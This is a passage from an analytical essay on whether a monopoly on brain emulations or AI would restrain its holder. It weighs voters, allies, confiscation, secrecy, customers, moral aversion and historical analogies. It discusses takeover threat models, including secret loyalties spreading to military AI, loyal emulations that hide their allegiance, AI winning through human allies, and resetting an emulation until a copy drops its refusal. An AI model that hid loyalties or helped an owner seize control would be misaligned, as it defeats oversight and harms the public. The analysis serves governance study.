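Davidson and colleagues worry that the head of an AI company could give its systems secret loyalties, which would then spread to the army as each generation of AI built the next. An emulation project could do this more simply by scanning someone who was already loyal to its owner and good at hiding it. They propose, among other safeguards, that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, but a government could not do the same for emulated staff if only one project produced them.

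### Voters, allies and shareholders

Governments that depend on voters and allies have to consider what both will tolerate. Patell and Guest ask whether this constraint would let the United States convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other states can normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a country with a decisive strategic advantage might no longer care how they treated it.

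Gestures of goodwill would not reassure a rival, because a government makes the same sacrifice whether or not it later keeps its promise. Suppose it would gain *G* by breaking the promise. A penalty *C* that it suffers only if it breaks the promise makes the promise believable when *C* is greater than *G*. A sacrifice *S* that it makes either way does not affect the choice, because *G* − *S* is greater than −*S* whenever *G* is positive. An aggressive government would willingly make that sacrifice to avoid a preventive war, and would break its promise later.

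Patell and Guest are somewhat more hopeful about escrow, in which a country hands over assets and gets them back only if it keeps its promise. But if emulated labour made the economy grow very fast, a sum that looked enormous when the government signed might be trivial a few years later. The government's intentions could also change, through an election or because its leaders grew used to having so much power.

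Allies would have more influence over a state project while it still needed their goods. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by the research group Forethought on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work), suggests that other countries could threaten to withhold parts for making chips. But an embargo would act slowly, because the chips already in the project's data centres would keep working. A six-month lead might end before the shortage mattered.

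A private project would answer to directors and shareholders instead of voters. Forethought warns that companies' rules were not designed to control political power, and that a chief executive could outwit the board, win it over or ignore it. A chief executive who controls most of the votes, as at SpaceX, would not need to do any of these things.

### Confiscation

The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks a government would probably stop a company that became too powerful. He said this in the reading group, in reply to a suggestion that an AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage by stealing wealth faster than the world economy grew. He also said that this would work only if the project was better at theft than everyone else.

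He considered AI better suited to productive work than to war, which also needs a lot of equipment and personnel. He therefore thought an economically dominant firm would be much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to seize the world's resources without serious repercussions. He pointed out that even if a team with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces.

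Christiano's argument fits emulation well, at least on the gradual route. A firm with thousands of emulated engineers might be very rich, but its data centres would be large, immobile and within reach of the local police. Eckersley and Sandberg think property rights in processing time would make emulation safer. Owners would normally need a government to enforce those rights, and a government strong enough to do so could also take the processors.

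He made an exception for sudden, unexpected jumps. A company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might end up with 90 per cent if its assets abruptly became far more valuable. He thought this fairly unlikely, and even less likely if people communicated clearly about what was coming. The sudden route to emulation is such a case, because a store of brain scans could become valuable overnight, leaving officials little time to decide what to do about the scans' owner.

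Confiscation would transfer the company's monopoly to a state. Forethought agrees that a company is less likely than a government to become a de facto world government, since its own government can monitor it and take it over, but adds that "the same constraints do not bind" government projects. Christiano's argument is therefore good evidence that a company wouldn't rule the world, but weak evidence that nobody would.

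Forethought still prefers a government project to a private one, because democratic government is the best-tested way of controlling political power. It would like several democracies to run the project together under a temporary agreement that they would have to renegotiate, as Intelsat's members did. It describes the note as work in progress and holds these views weakly.

A government that seized a project's emulations might gain less than it expected, because they could remain loyal to their former owner and other copies might be running abroad. It would be safer to take the scanners and equations and emulate its own people, though that would take months.

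### Secrecy and customers

A project that feared exposure would use its emulations sparingly in public, as the British did with Ultra. A state could keep this up for longer than a company, because it can classify the work and hide the cost in a defence budget, while a company has to explain its spending to investors. The restraint would end once the secret came out, because the owner would have no secrecy left to protect and, with rivals about to start catching up, would have a motive to use everything it had prepared. A hidden project also couldn't reassure other countries in advance without revealing that it existed.

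The need for customers would affect companies more than governments. Running Colossus 2 for a year would cost about $19 billion. Few companies could pay that for long without selling something, while a large state could pay it from taxes.

A sole project would have less need to please its customers than a competitive firm. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that competition gives AI developers a very strong incentive to sell better products to more people for less money. Competitors also have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's misconduct. A government could order a single project to let other companies sell access to its models, or forbid it from investing in the media or lobbying politicians. But these rules would be policy choices, which are easier to abandon than habits a company needs to survive.

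A sole emulation firm could therefore keep its best workers for itself and rent out the others. It would still need some customers until its emulations could supply or buy everything it used. Patient investors would make this need less of a restraint, because they might fund the project for years in the hope of a much larger reward.

### Moral aversion

Truman's moral objection to the atomic bomb was that it killed civilians. An emulation project might be able to gain control without killing anyone, by watching people closely, outbidding them or persuading them. His objection would not apply to those methods, and leaders who would never start a nuclear war might be willing to use them. Bostrom likewise expects a first strike to be much more tempting if it kills fewer people.

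Moral aversion could restrain both state and private projects, but it would depend on a few individuals in either case. States change leaders from time to time, so an unscrupulous president may succeed a scrupulous one, or the reverse. A private owner may stay in charge for decades, so other people would be relying on one person's character.

Emulations might refuse to take part, as human officials can. But the owner could then restore the emulation to an earlier state and try a different argument. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of persuading a fresh copy, 300 attempts would give the owner a 95 per cent chance of persuading at least one. The owner could then make all later copies from the one that had agreed. An emulation's conscience would be a dependable safeguard only if someone other than the owner controlled the resets.

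### Uncertainty about the lead

Groves saw no reason to hurry because he expected a long atomic monopoly. A monopolist that expected to lose its lead within months might act while it still could. Uncertainty would therefore restrain a project mainly when its leaders thought they had plenty of time or doubted that their advantage was real. A state can spy on foreign rivals but still misjudge them, as the CIA did when it forecast the Soviet bomb. A company would understand the technology better but probably know less about secret programmes abroad.

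Rivals would be uncertain too. Patell and Guest list three things a foreign government might doubt: that a decisive strategic advantage is possible at all, that the United States is about to get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy other countries. A government that gave each a 50 per cent chance, conditional on the ones before, would put the danger at 12.5 per cent. A promise that halved the third probability would reduce the danger to about 6 per cent, which might be enough to avert a preventive war. The promise would need to hold only until the rival caught up.

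According to Bostrom, a project could escape this uncertainty if its emulations invented a self-improving AI and progress then became so fast that a lead of a few days was decisive. He thinks a leader would be more likely to use its advantage at that stage, partly because it would have far better advice about the consequences. He adds that the lead would give no such advantage if spying had sped up as much as research.

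### How far the analogy holds

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics of this approach point to many of the differences between AI and the bomb that Zaidi and Dafoe also list. Hatz replies that a comparison can still provide useful concepts and warnings, and that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. But Hatz acknowledges that nobody can rerun history to see what would have happened otherwise, and that a single case with biased records is weak evidence.

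Emulation differs from the bomb in ways that make restraint less likely. Bombs can destroy a rival's factories but can't produce anything for their owner, so the United States could gain from its monopoly only by threatening or attacking someone, and it had good reasons to do neither. An emulation project could grow stronger every day by putting its copies to work, without its leaders ever having to decide whether to become aggressors. Fear of retaliation and moral aversion discourage dramatic acts, but they might do little to slow such gradual growth.

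Cryptography is also an imperfect guide, because codebreakers risked their advantage each time they acted on it, whereas a project that sold emulated labour would earn money to buy more computers. Selling openly would give up secrecy, but the project could choose when to do that. Space launch is the closest precedent for selling labour, although a rocket company, unlike an emulation project, can't use its product to replace its own staff.

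The choice of cases may also make monopolists look more restrained than they usually are. American governments or companies held or shared five of the eight monopolies in the table, Britain held two, and Russia was the only authoritarian holder. Every holder faced strong rivals or had valuable customers.

A reader in KatjaGrace's group gave the less comfortable example of the sixteenth-century Spanish conquests, in which a few hundred men with better weapons conquered the Aztec empire and a similar force conquered the Incas. Others objected that European diseases, hostage-taking and many local allies accounted for much of the Spanish success. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could also win by finding human allies. Cortés and Pizarro, who did not hold back, had no powerful customers to please and little retaliation to fear from across the Atlantic.

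The lengths of past leads are a poor guide to how long an emulation project's lead would last, because they depended on details such as the supply of uranium or the cost of rockets. Truman's refusal to start an atomic war is also weak evidence of what someone would do if they could take control without bloodshed. The behaviour of customers and rivals is more likely to carry over, since a country that fears being attacked or refused service has the same motive to find an alternative whatever the technology.

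Dependence on others has also limited what monopolists could do. The United States needed allies, Russia needed NASA, and SpaceX needs customers. Dependence should limit an emulation project too, while it has only a few dozen expensive copies and relies on human workers for everything else. These cases are much less reassuring about a state with enough emulations and robots to do without human workers.
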